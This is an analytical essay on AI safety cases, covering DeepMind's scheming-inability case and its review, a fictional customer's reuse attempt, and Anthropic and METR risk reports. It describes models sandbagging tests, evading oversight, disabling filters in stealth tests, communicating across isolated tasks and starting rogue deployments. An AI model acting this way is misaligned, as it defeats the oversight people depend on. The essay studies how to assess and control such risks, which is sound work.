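Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 49% chance of being caught, and otherwise fails unnoticed. If attempts happen one at a time, the chance that one succeeds before any is caught is 0.01/0.50, or 2%. But if 100 agents try at once, the developer has no time to react between attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An assessment that stopped at step 5 would miss most of this risk.

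Even the 2% may be too low, because an AI system that fails without getting caught may learn something about the safeguards that helps it next time. Clymer and colleagues suggest allowing for this by giving the AI a generous number of practice attempts before measuring its success rate.

Step 6 is harder to carry out because developers can't realistically test thousands of agents on a coordinated attack. They could instead measure how the quality of weapons research improves as the number of agents rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. They could also estimate how many forbidden messages agents could exchange before a monitor noticed. Both tests have weaknesses. For example, agents might hide their abilities as the group grows, although checking a random sample of their work could expose extreme cases.

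The dangers described at this step mostly come from many AI systems acting together. Conflicts between organisations, like the one at Überlingen, get much less attention. If a supplier's safeguard pauses an agent while the customer's safeguard restarts it, the conflict may create a hazard even with a single agent that isn't trying to do harm. An STPA map that included both companies would be useful.

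### What carries over to a general-purpose model

These methods were developed for equipment with a specified purpose. Nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose model or every way it might go wrong, so there is a serious argument that the methods don't suit such models.

Failure rates are the part of a safety manual least likely to transfer to AI models, because a model's failure rate depends on what its users ask for and how hard attackers try. Under EN 50129, engineers calculate probabilities only for random hardware faults. According to NEN's edition of the standard, design faults can't be assessed quantitatively, and calculating probabilities for attacks on IT systems is infeasible. Most of the worrying failures of AI models are design faults or the result of attacks. The 61508 Association notes that even for physical equipment, engineers can predict failure rates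 only to within an order of magnitude.

Independence between modules is also doubtful. If an agent and its monitor run on the same model, one weakness may disable both, just as one conversion error disabled both of Ariane 5's units. According to NEN's text, more generic systems usually need more application conditions, and a long list can make integration very laborious. A model that people can use for almost anything could need an unmanageable number of conditions.

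Feakins and colleagues, who generally favour borrowing from safety engineering, expect many of its quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI. They are also doubtful about formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software meets a specification. Frontier AI also doesn't yet have the kind of established standards from which engineers in other industries can derive detailed safety requirements. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* cites a more pessimistic argument by Maas, that AI systems are prone to accidents because they are complex, opaque and fast, and because their designers have competing objectives. If so, limiting their use in important services may do more good than analysing them better.

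The safety element out of context exists because suppliers don't know how customers will use a component. A model supplier could limit its claim to, say, writing code in an isolated workspace, without having to list every possible use. If it left legal advice out of scope, a law firm would know it needed its own argument. Many useful conditions concern the customer's set-up, such as who can stop the model, and the supplier can list those without understanding everything inside the model.

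EN 50129 has a procedure for bought-in equipment whose behaviour is too complex to describe fully. Engineers treat the equipment as a black box and identify the dangerous failures that could appear at its boundary. For each failure, they have to show that it can't credibly happen, provide a full safety demonstration, or add something outside the box that forces the system into a safe state in time.

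How well this works for AI depends on how much the model can do. If a model only sorts customers' messages into ten queues, engineers can consider what happens when a message goes to each wrong queue, without knowing why the model would make the mistake. An agent that can run any command on a computer has too many possible failures to consider one by one, so the integrator has to reduce the number by restricting the agent's permissions.

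STPA fits for a similar reason. Analysts can assume the model might give any command it has permission to give, at the worst possible time, then look for controls that would prevent harm. Feakins and colleagues likewise think the study of emergence, behaviour that arises from a whole system rather than one part, may help with language models. But the map has to show every channel. OpenAI's models found ways to communicate between tasks their developers thought were isolated, and a map drawn beforehand would have left those links out.

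The methods therefore look most useful to an integrator with a narrow task and firm control over what the model can access. They are much less useful to a supplier that wants to guarantee a model's safety for all customers. Like any conditions on customers, they do little to stop people who intend to misuse the model.

Integrators also lack documents to start from. Barrett and colleagues, who tried reusing one developer's case, found that customers would benefit from component safety cases, which are written so that builders of larger systems can rely on them, but frontier AI developers don't currently provide any. Customers could use the black-box procedure instead, but it requires basic information from the supplier, including failure rates and conditions of use. It also requires a plan for handling changes to the product, such as switching off automatic updates, which may not be possible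 when the supplier runs the model on its own servers.

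## Google DeepMind's scheming safety case, reviewed and then reused

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and eight colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. The paper presents a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the company's most capable model, could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Outside reviewers published a critique in April 2026, and Barrett and colleagues' attempt to reuse the case for another company followed in August.

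### The argument and its tests

The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Stealth here is the ability to get round ordinary oversight. Situational awareness is the ability to work out relevant facts about one's own deployment and use them. If H is severe harm, S is stealth and A is awareness, the argument is:

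H → (S and A)

not S, or not A

therefore, not H

The logic is valid, so the conclusion is true if both premises are, and showing that the model lacks either ability would be enough.

Phuong and colleagues defended the stealth requirement by comparing the model with employees. They reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging companies, so a model under similar oversight would need to be about as stealthy as those people. They defended the awareness requirement by appealing to expert consensus.

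The evidence for the second premise came from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model handles customer support requests and can resolve more of them if it breaks the company's rules without an overseer catching it. In the awareness tests, the model often has to realise that a settings file is limiting it and then change the file. For example, it might need to turn off a swear-word filter before it can write an angry email.

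Google DeepMind tested a preview version from March 2025, using scaffolds that had the model reason step by step and reflect on its work. The model failed all 50 attempts on eight of the eleven awareness tests. Its best success rate on the other three was 42%, on a test where it had to give itself access to a disabled tool. It did badly on three of the five stealth tests and about as well as people on the other two. In one of those two, it swayed people's decisions without their noticing in 44% of attempts.

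### Six reviewers and an undefined system

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports the outside review, which took the six part-time reviewers about four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with them. Each reviewer first read the case alone, so that they wouldn't all settle on the same objections. They then tried to show that the system was unsafe, because a case's authors tend to look for confirming evidence.

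The reviewers had to draw their own map of the system because they couldn't tell which parts the case covered, how widely Google would use the system, or whether misuse of a scheming model was in scope. Their map has 11 components in four layers: the people who set tasks and review the results; the scaffold (the software that assembles prompts) and the memory; the language model; and the tools, permissions, monitors, logs and incident procedures. According to the reviewers, Google DeepMind's tests examined only the language model. That is slightly overstated, because the tests did use scaffolds, but a scaffold that helps a model reflect is far simpler than an agent with months of saved notes and access to a company's files.

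The missing components matter because they could supply the two abilities the model is supposed to lack. If an employee pastes the monitoring instructions into the model's prompt, it may not need to work out how its overseers monitor it. A scaffold might also divide a large sabotage project into small steps, none of which looks suspicious, for a model that is poor at hiding such a project. The tests could correctly find that the model lacks both abilities while the system around it has them.

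For this reason, the reviewers recommend that the case show the absence of both abilities instead of either one. If some harms require only stealth and others only awareness, the first premise becomes

H → (S or A)

and the conclusion "not H" then requires both "not S" and "not A". This is a sensible repair, but the reviewers' own scenarios suggest that it doesn't go far enough. In one, an engineer's coding agent changes the settings of a cloud service, a colleague approves the change, and the service fails for payment companies, airlines and hospitals. In another, a safety researcher tests an agent in an environment that has a privileged account and an open internet connection by mistake. The reviewers consider stealth and awareness helpful in these scenarios but not necessary. Anthropic's incidents with an outside partner's tests, disclosed that July, also began with an internet connection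 that nobody meant to leave open.

The reviewers asked about combined misuse and misalignment partly because of how Google DeepMind sorts risks. They worked from version 3.0 of its safety framework, and Google DeepMind dates version 3.1 to 17 April 2026, ten days before the review's date. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version merges the misalignment and machine learning research categories. That may help with risks that fall between the two, but the reviewers had asked about misalignment combined with misuse.

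### CrowdStrike, Knight Capital and a better example

Google DeepMind's comparison with employees depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The argument's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence, but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph drawing the analogy. As counterexamples, they gave the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital accidents described earlier, neither of which required anyone to hide anything.

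The strength of these counterexamples depends on what the safety case covers. The top-level claim in its diagram doesn't mention scheming. If the claim covers harm from any cause, the CrowdStrike accident is close to a direct counterexample, because people under ordinary oversight caused a loss of more than $1 billion. If it covers only scheming, the accident is weaker evidence, because the people involved weren't trying to cause harm.

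A defender of the case could add that companies make huge numbers of software changes and disasters on this scale are rare, so ordinary checks must stop nearly all the dangerous changes. But a scheming model would deliberately look for changes that reviewers miss, and any they caught could pass for an honest mistake. Finding a change that gets past review might still take considerable skill. The accidents are therefore good reason to doubt that a schemer needs the stealth of the most skilled humans, but not to think it needs none.

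One example fits the premise better than either accident, but the reviewers mention it only in an appendix. In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion closing the unauthorised positions of one trader, who had hidden them with fictitious trades. He deliberately deceived the people overseeing him, and the loss was well above $1 billion. Google DeepMind could reply that he was one of the rare people with exceptional stealth, but nobody could check that because the paper doesn't define "top human-level".

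The premise is therefore false for companies in general, unless "top human-level" is loose enough to include anyone who succeeds. It could still be true of Google, whose controls the reviewers couldn't examine.

### How much the tests establish

On the second premise, the reviewers found that the test results give moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on the tasks Google DeepMind designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use.

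Part of the problem is that the tests overlap. Nine of the eleven awareness tests depend on the model realising that it can't finish its task without changing a settings file, so the reviewers count the eleven as about three distinct tests. They found only two of the five stealth tests really informative. In one, the model must hide the evidence of what it did, and in the other, it must get forbidden content past an automatic detector.

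Even a perfect record of failure leaves some uncertainty. If a model succeeded 6% of the time, and its attempts were independent, the chance that it would fail all 50 would be

0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. Eight sets of 50 failures are therefore compatible with a success rate of several per cent on any one of those tests. That may be reassuring if a failed attempt exposes the model, since a schemer that usually fails would probably get caught. It is less reassuring if failures look like ordinary errors and the model has thousands of chances.

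A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Google DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but didn't rule it out. Sandbagging is a particular problem for tests of situational awareness, because a model that understood its situation well enough could have a reason to fail them.

The reviewers list 20 doubts about the logic of the argument and say Google DeepMind had already raised 10 of them. For example, AI may work too fast for humans to oversee, and the human scores used for comparison were noisy and came from few people. The company's openness made the review easier. But the reviewers object that it did not resolve these doubts, or estimate the remaining risk and explain why it was acceptable.

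### Was it only research?

Google DeepMind's best defence is that the reviewers may have judged a research paper as if it were a document authorising a release. They say they applied the standard for a deployment decision but could not tell whether anyone had used the safety case to make one.

Some evidence suggests that the case was exploratory. It appeared under version 2.0 of the company's safety framework, and Google DeepMind (2025) later described that version's approach to deceptive models as exploratory. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, still called its misalignment levels illustrative and attached no explicit criteria for acceptable risk to them. The case therefore had no formal standard to meet. It also appeared in May, after the model's public release. Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in late March without a safety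 report, although staff could have seen the case's results before it was published.

However, Google cited the case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public summary of the model's abilities and risks. In the card, Google reported that the model had not reached an alert threshold and assumed that new models would not reach one before the next round of tests. A reader could reasonably think that the company was relying on the case.

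Many of the reviewers' objections are weaker if the case was research, because a paper about new tests doesn't need a full list of hazards, a numerical risk target or an estimate of confidence in its conclusion. The reviewers say that the gaps reflect the state of the field, not just Google DeepMind's work. They call the tests thoughtful, commend the company for making them public, and consider the argument unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses. They also credit the argument with avoiding the harder task of proving that the model is aligned.

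The objection about the boundary still holds, however. Even an exploratory paper should specify which system it describes, because otherwise other researchers can't tell where its results apply. Google DeepMind could have stated the paper's purpose in one sentence, and the reviewers ask developers to say whether a safety case is meant to justify a deployment, sketch a method or explore an idea.

### A customer tries to rely on it

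The August trial examined what would happen if a customer used the case as part of its own safety case. Stephen Barrett led both the review and the trial, and the trial adopted many of the review's objections, so it isn't an independent second opinion. The trial was mainly meant to test a method for checking whether decision-makers understand what they are approving. Four people worked on it for 12 weeks, supported by a team leader and the method's developer. Some played the experts who write a safety case, and others played the manager who must rely on it.

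The fictional customer, RobotCorp, makes robots that work beside people in places such as car factories and biology laboratories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to help write robot software faster. RobotCorp already has an adequate safety case for code written by people, so the team had to consider only the new dangers from the agent, whether it was scheming or making mistakes. The original plan was to let the whole company use the agent.

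The team began with Google DeepMind's case and met three obstacles. One was that the claim relies on Google's own oversight, which customers don't get. Barrett and colleagues argue that this makes the "inability" case a control case. If a model needs exceptional stealth only because people are watching it, the claim depends on that monitoring as well as on the model's limits. An argument based on the model's inability alone would also have applied at RobotCorp.

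Another obstacle was the size of the harm. RobotCorp would not accept a loss above $10 million, a hundredth of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and it also counted any death, or more than one casualty, as unacceptable. If L is the loss, then

P(L > $10 million) ≥ P(L > $1 billion)

because every loss above $1 billion is also above $10 million. Showing that the probability on the right is tiny sets no upper limit on the one on the left. A robot that killed one worker would be unacceptable to RobotCorp, but it would be far below the severe harm that the reviewers took Google DeepMind's case to be about.

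Finally, Google DeepMind's and the reviewers' doubts were still unresolved, and the team couldn't find a way to resolve the important ones. RobotCorp would have based its safety case on an argument that Google DeepMind had already said might fail in particular places.

It would be unfair to criticize Google DeepMind's paper as research for any of this, because the paper is about Google and not about customers, but RobotCorp had nothing better to use.

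### Redrawing the boundary

The team then changed the system and the decision until it had a safety case it might be able to make. It limited the agent to the product development team, partly because safety staff might otherwise use the agent to build the controls meant to catch it. The team also extended the assured system beyond the configured agent to include the software development process and the robots' own safety mechanisms.

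| | Google DeepMind's case | RobotCorp's case |
|---|---|---|
| System | An "AI model", with no stated boundary | The configured agent, the software development process and the robots' safety mechanisms |
| Setting | "Internal deployment" | The product development team |
| Harm | "Severe harm", undefined | A loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty |
| Period | The model's immediate successors within four months | Three months, with new checks after every change of configuration |
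| Decision | Unclear | Whether to fund more work on controls and evidence |

Including the robots gives RobotCorp a second barrier. Harmful code has to get past the company's checks, and then the robot's physical limits have to fail as well:

P(harm) = P(harmful code gets into the product) × P(physical limits fail, given that code)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each probability on the right is 1 in 200. The probability of harm is then 1 in 40,000, the level RobotCorp needs for this route. Without the physical limits, the code checks alone would have to reach 1 in 40,000, which would be much harder to demonstrate.

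The calculation works only if code that gets past the checks can't switch off the physical limits, so the team specified limits that software can't override and denied the agent access to safety-critical settings. RobotCorp also has to show that these limits work, because they are now inside the system boundary.

The team dropped Google DeepMind's assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on people. The assumption had no number attached, so no measurement could disprove it. RobotCorp's case would instead set the share of deliberately planted faults that the code checks must catch, which the company could test. The team kept the rest of Google DeepMind's argument as extra support, but plans to remove it because the same argument is criticised elsewhere in the case.

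### Most of the risk is still somebody else's

RobotCorp's top-level claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm from the agent over three months is below 1 in 10,000. The team divided this allowance by cause:

| Cause of harm | Allowance | What the trial did |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left it to a separate safety case |
| The agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | Left it to a separate safety case |
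| The agent's scheming | 1 in 40,000 | Developed part of an argument |
| Total | 1 in 10,000 | |

The trial therefore developed an argument for only a quarter of the allowance. The project did not cover the other safety cases, and until someone writes them, the top-level claim has no support for the remaining three quarters. This is a known danger of leaving a threat to another document, although the team said clearly that it had done so.

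The most awkward omission is mistakes, because the chief executive had asked about them and they can happen without bad intentions. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case had also warned that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm. The robots' physical limits would stop some mistakes as well as sabotage, but the team didn't estimate how many.

The scheming allowance also has to cover two ways the agent could cause harm. It could write dangerous robot code, or it could act directly on RobotCorp's own systems, for example by diverting money. The current draft uses the entire 1 in 40,000 for dangerous code, which leaves nothing for direct action. The team notes that it hasn't yet divided the allowance between the two. It also never derived the overall figure of 1 in 10,000, so the numbers are best read as an illustration of how such a case would fit together.

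The three-month window covers only the agent's time at work, whereas the team counts harm over the whole life of the robots. Code written in the second month could injure someone in the fifth year, and switching off the agent wouldn't remove that code. If RobotCorp found that the agent had been scheming, it would have to audit every product containing the agent's work and perhaps recall some of them. The team member who examined this part of the case wasn't sure that this would work at scale.

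The agent might also become more capable during the window. As it accumulates notes, it could learn how the code is organized and what the reviewers tend to miss. A rule that requires new checks only when the model, scaffold or permissions change wouldn't detect this.

### A smaller decision

After all these changes, RobotCorp still couldn't justify using the agent, because most of the evidence for the new controls didn't exist. The team therefore postponed the deployment decision to a later meeting. For now, the head of product development would decide only whether to pay for building the controls and gathering the evidence.

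This seems the right response to a weak safety case. The company can reverse a decision to fund more work, and funding doesn't put the agent's code into a robot near people. To support that decision, the case only has to show that success is plausible, which is much easier than showing that the agent is safe.

But a decision about funding also needs an estimate of what the controls would cost and how much time the agent would save. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't make one, so the trial didn't fully support even this smaller decision. One team member also worried that the trial might be the first of an endless series. If tests can never rule out sandbagging, RobotCorp could keep paying for more evidence and still be about as uncertain when it eventually has to decide about deployment.

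### What a component safety case would have to contain

Barrett and colleagues conclude that frontier developers should supply component safety cases with their models, as suppliers do under the industrial standards for safety equipment. They ask for three kinds of information:

- the conditions under which the developer's safety claim holds, and what the customer must do to meet them
- the ways the model can fail or scheme, with an analysis of how reliable it is
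- capability results for a named configuration, in a form that customers can use to decide how strong their own controls need to be

If Google DeepMind had described the oversight its claim relied on, RobotCorp could have compared it with its own and seen what was missing. That would have removed much of RobotCorp's first obstacle. Some of the description would be sensitive, though, because it would help anyone trying to get around Google's controls. The reviewers suggest showing such material to trusted reviewers under controlled access, but a developer could hardly do that for every customer.

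Information about failures would help with the second obstacle. Google DeepMind can't know what a bad line of code would do to a robot in a car factory, but it could report how often a particular version of the agent, with particular permissions, slips a harmful change past a reviewer. RobotCorp could then work out what such a change might do to its robots and how good its own checks would have to be.

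The unresolved doubts are harder to remove. If nobody can tell whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because it chose to fail, a component safety case that includes the result passes that doubt on to the customer. Barrett and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop working for the most capable models, and cite the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A case based on alignment would serve customers just as well, since it would hold wherever they used the model, but the team knows of none. For now, customers have to design their own controls and write the safety case for those controls themselves, and after 12 weeks the team at RobotCorp had only an unfinished draft.

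## Company-wide risk reports and laws that widen the boundary

A customer such as RobotCorp can argue only about its own part of the risk, while the developer can see far more, including staff tools, contractors, tests and models that no customer will use. In 2026, Anthropic and METR both published periodic assessments that cover a developer's activities together, whether or not a model is about to be released. Several laws have moved partway toward this approach.

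### Assessing a company instead of a model

In February 2026, Anthropic described its first *Risk Report* as "a risk assessment of Anthropic's activities as a whole". It covers every model the company runs, including those only staff use. Unlike the system cards Anthropic publishes with new models, it also covers the safeguards and security around the models and includes an assessment of how much risk remains.

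The February report considers four kinds of catastrophe: sabotage by AI models inside powerful organisations, AI that automates research and development, known chemical or biological weapons, and new chemical or biological weapons. For each, Anthropic focuses on one or two models and covers the rest briefly. For known weapons, it chose Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model under its stronger safeguards, and Claude Sonnet 4, the most capable under its weaker ones. Focusing on the most capable models is sensible for misuse, because a weaker model behind the same safeguards should give an attacker less help.

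For each risk, Anthropic also set out to estimate both how much its systems add to the risk other developers' systems already pose and how much risk the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The second estimate partly addresses the earlier objection to judging open-weight releases by marginal risk, that many small increases can add up to a large one.

The August edition mainly covers Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it is less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than it was in earlier reports.

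METR applied the same idea to several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also shared private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR calls the exercise "entity-based rather than model-specific" and designed it to be repeated periodically.

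METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). It concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but did not have the means to make one that could survive a serious effort to remove it.

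Company-wide assessments haven't replaced tests of single models. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside its reviews of companies' risk assessments.

A wide boundary doesn't guarantee that the assessors will think of everything inside it. The February *Risk Report*, for example, missed the contractor gap that The Next Web described.

### How Anthropic chooses its threats

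The February report covers the whole company but only a few of the ways the company could do harm. Anthropic calls the report "focused on our most highly prioritized threat models" and gives its criteria in an appendix. A threat should have both high potential damage and high likelihood, and AI should create risk beyond what other technologies do. Anthropic also considers history, giving lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past unless AI is likely to change the pattern. It gives some extra weight to threats that come with little warning and to those whose solutions would help with other threats.

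The argument for this selectiveness is that a company will develop better safeguards by studying a few threats closely than by spreading its staff across many. Anthropic says that other teams handle issues such as self-harm, child safety, political bias and effects on jobs. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it means that "the activities as a whole" describes where harm might start, and a reader could easily think it also describes the range of harms.

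Four exclusions deserve a closer look, because each leaves out something that has either already happened or plausibly could soon:

| Threat | Anthropic, February | Anthropic, August | METR, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future models | Only where today's models could corrupt them | Only where today's models could corrupt them | Not assessed, though METR expected the risk to grow within months |
| Honest mistakes by AI | Included under sabotage | Excluded from the misalignment chapter | Outside the question, unless they lead to a rogue deployment |
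| Cyberattack as a category of its own | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Indirect undermining of human control | Partly included | Partly included | Excluded |

### Cyberattacks and honest mistakes

None of Anthropic's chapters is about people using its models to hack. In February, the company mentioned its research on AI-assisted cyberattacks only as an example of work it does outside these reports. Its criteria may explain the omission, since cyberattacks have caused heavy financial losses but none has done damage on the scale of a pandemic. The chapters do cover hacking as a step towards other catastrophes, for example if a model breaks out of Anthropic's systems and runs itself elsewhere.

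Mowshowitz understands the argument that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough, but finds the omission odd and thinks Anthropic needs to deal with the threat in practice. Two reports from August support this view. Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Anthropic raised its own misalignment rating because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, even though its argument about misalignment wasn't designed to deal with hacking.

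Anthropic's February account of sabotage included models that make "innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations", but the equivalent chapter of its April risk report on Mythos Preview "does not cover risks from 'honest mistakes' or intentional misuse". The August report has the same exclusion, so a model that ruins a safety experiment through careless coding, for example, is no longer in scope.

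The change may have made the reports more accurate, by dropping a claim of coverage that Anthropic's argument never supported. Even in February, most of the argument was about whether Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals, and evidence that a model has good intentions is a poor guide to how often it makes mistakes. But someone who read only the August edition would not learn that the company had once counted this threat as part of the problem.

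Mowshowitz mainly objects that mistakes and misalignment are hard to separate. In his view, much of the harm in the OpenAI incidents was incidental to what the agents were trying to do, but it still disrupted training. He also relays a point from AI safety researcher Nate Soares that an agent might carelessly set up a group of assistant agents, which might then pursue the wrong aims. The first agent's mistake would then have caused misalignment. If this is right, an assessment that excludes mistakes also excludes one way misalignment begins.

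### Future models and dangers that nobody listed

The August report assesses current models. It considers whether they could damage future ones, for example by leaving hidden weaknesses in code or poisoning training data, but it doesn't estimate how dangerous the next model will be. Mowshowitz would like a forecast and an account of what Anthropic needs to do before the risk arrives, but he mostly accepts the omission because the report is already 186 pages long.

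A better reason than length for leaving out a forecast is that it would be much weaker evidence than the rest of the report, because no one can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A forecast would still be useful for planning. METR made a short one in May, saying it expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to remove within months.

Anthropic's argument about misalignment also relies on a list of eight pathways to catastrophe, such as holding back effort on safety research, escaping from the company's servers, or skewing decisions in major governments. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic…* (2026) explains how the company divides the total:

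R(total) = R(listed) + R(unlisted) + R(engineered)

The first term is the risk from accidental misalignment that does harm through one of the eight pathways. The second is the risk from accidental misalignment that does harm in some other way. The third is the risk from misalignment that a person or another AI deliberately introduces.

Most of the chapter is about the first term. One claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", deals with the second, and the LessWrong post finds the support for it thin. On the post's reading, the argument is that Anthropic tried hard to think of pathways and these were the best it could find. Mowshowitz compares the problem to an exam whose questions the students wrote. If a company chooses eight dangers and prepares for those eight, doing well against them is weak evidence about how it would handle a ninth.

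Because the total is a sum of risks, it can't be lower than its largest part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the listed risk is 1 in 10,000 and the engineered risk is 10 in 10,000. Further work on the eight listed pathways could then remove at most one eleventh of the total. Anthropic rates the engineered risk as "low". Mowshowitz notes that this prevents an overall rating of "very low", however strong the rest of the argument is.

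### Losing control without a rogue deployment

According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an online summary of METR's May report, METR explicitly excluded the indirect undermining of human control. The summary calls such undermining arguably the most important near-term risk.

METR's definition of a rogue deployment leaves out some threats from agents that do only authorised work on authorised machines. Such an agent might write safety research that looks sound but misleads its readers, or give managers advice that makes them rely on it too much. It would not have started a rogue deployment, so there would be no unauthorised process to find and shut down.

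The narrower question about rogue deployments was probably easier to answer. METR could test whether agents had the skills to set up a hidden deployment, and ask companies about their safeguards against it. Gradual loss of influence has no single event to look for, and an honest but mediocre research assistant could cause some of the same damage. Excluding that threat is a good reason for a pilot to be modest about its conclusion, and METR's covers only rogue deployments.

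Anthropic's eight pathways cover part of what METR left out, including poor effort on safety research and interference with government decisions. But the two assessments don't combine into one argument, because METR assessed four companies in February and March, while Anthropic's August report assessed one company's models in July.

### What outside reviewers could see and print

Outside reviewers could in principle catch an exclusion that a company missed, but their chances depend on what the company shows them. METR's three reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports had quite different terms.

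For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February report, METR saw five passages redacted from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Jurkovic and colleagues had less to work from in the October review of the misalignment chapter. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's check before publication.

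A review based only on a company's own report can find bad reasoning and gaps between the claims and the evidence, but it is much less likely to find an access route that the report never mentions. The October review therefore gives some independent support to the August report's arguments but little assurance about that report's omissions.

For the November assessment of Anthropic's research speed, METR had far more access, but readers saw less of the evidence. Anthropic said its extensive redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to give its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose that redactions had affected the evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they protected.

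This arrangement is fairly honest, since readers know roughly where the gaps are. But they have to trust the step from evidence to conclusion, and no outsider can tell whether another expert would have interpreted the same data differently.

Companies in the May pilot had no right to approve the final report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could leave silently before approving the use of its private information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

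If companies leave silently, the report can mislead readers even if everything in it is true. Suppose 20 of 100 companies get bad results and half of those 20 leave. Readers would see bad results at 10 of the remaining 90 companies, or 11%, when the real rate is 20%. They couldn't correct for this because they wouldn't know that anyone had left. A reader's comment under the report's online summary blames the relationship between evaluator and company: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

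A company's own governing bodies could ask for more scrutiny of its risk reports. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees separate from its management, had the power to request an outside review of the August report. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust had not used that power and thinks it should next time.

### Assessors inside the building

An embedded assessor gets roughly the access an employee has and usually works in the company's offices. In September 2026, Charnock, Williams and colleagues argued for such assessments in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Most outside evaluators have tested models through an interface. They could measure how a model responds to requests, but could not find out which permissions it has inside the company, who reads its alerts or whether staff follow the written procedures.

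A company could build a copy of its internal set-up for outsiders to test, but it changes its models, tools and permissions all the time, and outsiders would struggle to check that the copy still matched. Assessors inside the company can examine the actual set-up, question the engineer who built it, attend meetings, and compare what the company says with what they see. This makes them more likely to notice when a document has left something out.

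Two such assessments had taken place by September. Both were useful, but neither came close to covering a whole company. In March, one METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found problems the company hadn't known about. The second assessment, in the summer, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. The investigators could ask how OpenAI had assembled the data, and they requested a more complete set of transcripts when the first proved limited. But they could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

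Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with how a company monitors its internal agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned. Assessors would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The company could redact sensitive details but not findings that merely embarrassed it, and the assessors would tell readers if a redaction mattered to their conclusions. Serious problems that managers left unresolved would go to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government.

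Companies have reason to hesitate, because assessors will learn trade secrets, some by accident, and may find things that expose the company to lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues mention the bank Capital One, which a court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company that joins a voluntary scheme also runs risks that its less careful competitors avoid. Banking has a partial answer to the worry about trade secrets. After supervising a bank, some senior American examiners can't take paid work from it for a year.

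Anthropic and OpenAI have since made agreements with outside evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from mid-November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

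An agreed scope is a system boundary, so it can also leave threats out. The three areas that Charnock and colleagues put first all concern the behaviour and control of AI systems. Anthropic's contractor gap concerned people, so an assessor who kept to those areas might never have looked at the feedback platforms. Charnock and colleagues do want assessments to extend further over time, so that they can find problems nobody had thought to look for.

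Some of its proposed security measures conflict with that aim. To protect trade secrets, Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping assessors physically apart from work unrelated to the assessment and limiting their access to what the task requires. These are normal precautions, but an assessor who sees only what the scope lists can't easily discover what it omits. One compromise would be to restrict access to secret research methods while giving assessors a complete inventory of who can use each model and through which route. That inventory would help with the most common kind of gap and would be of little use to a competitor.

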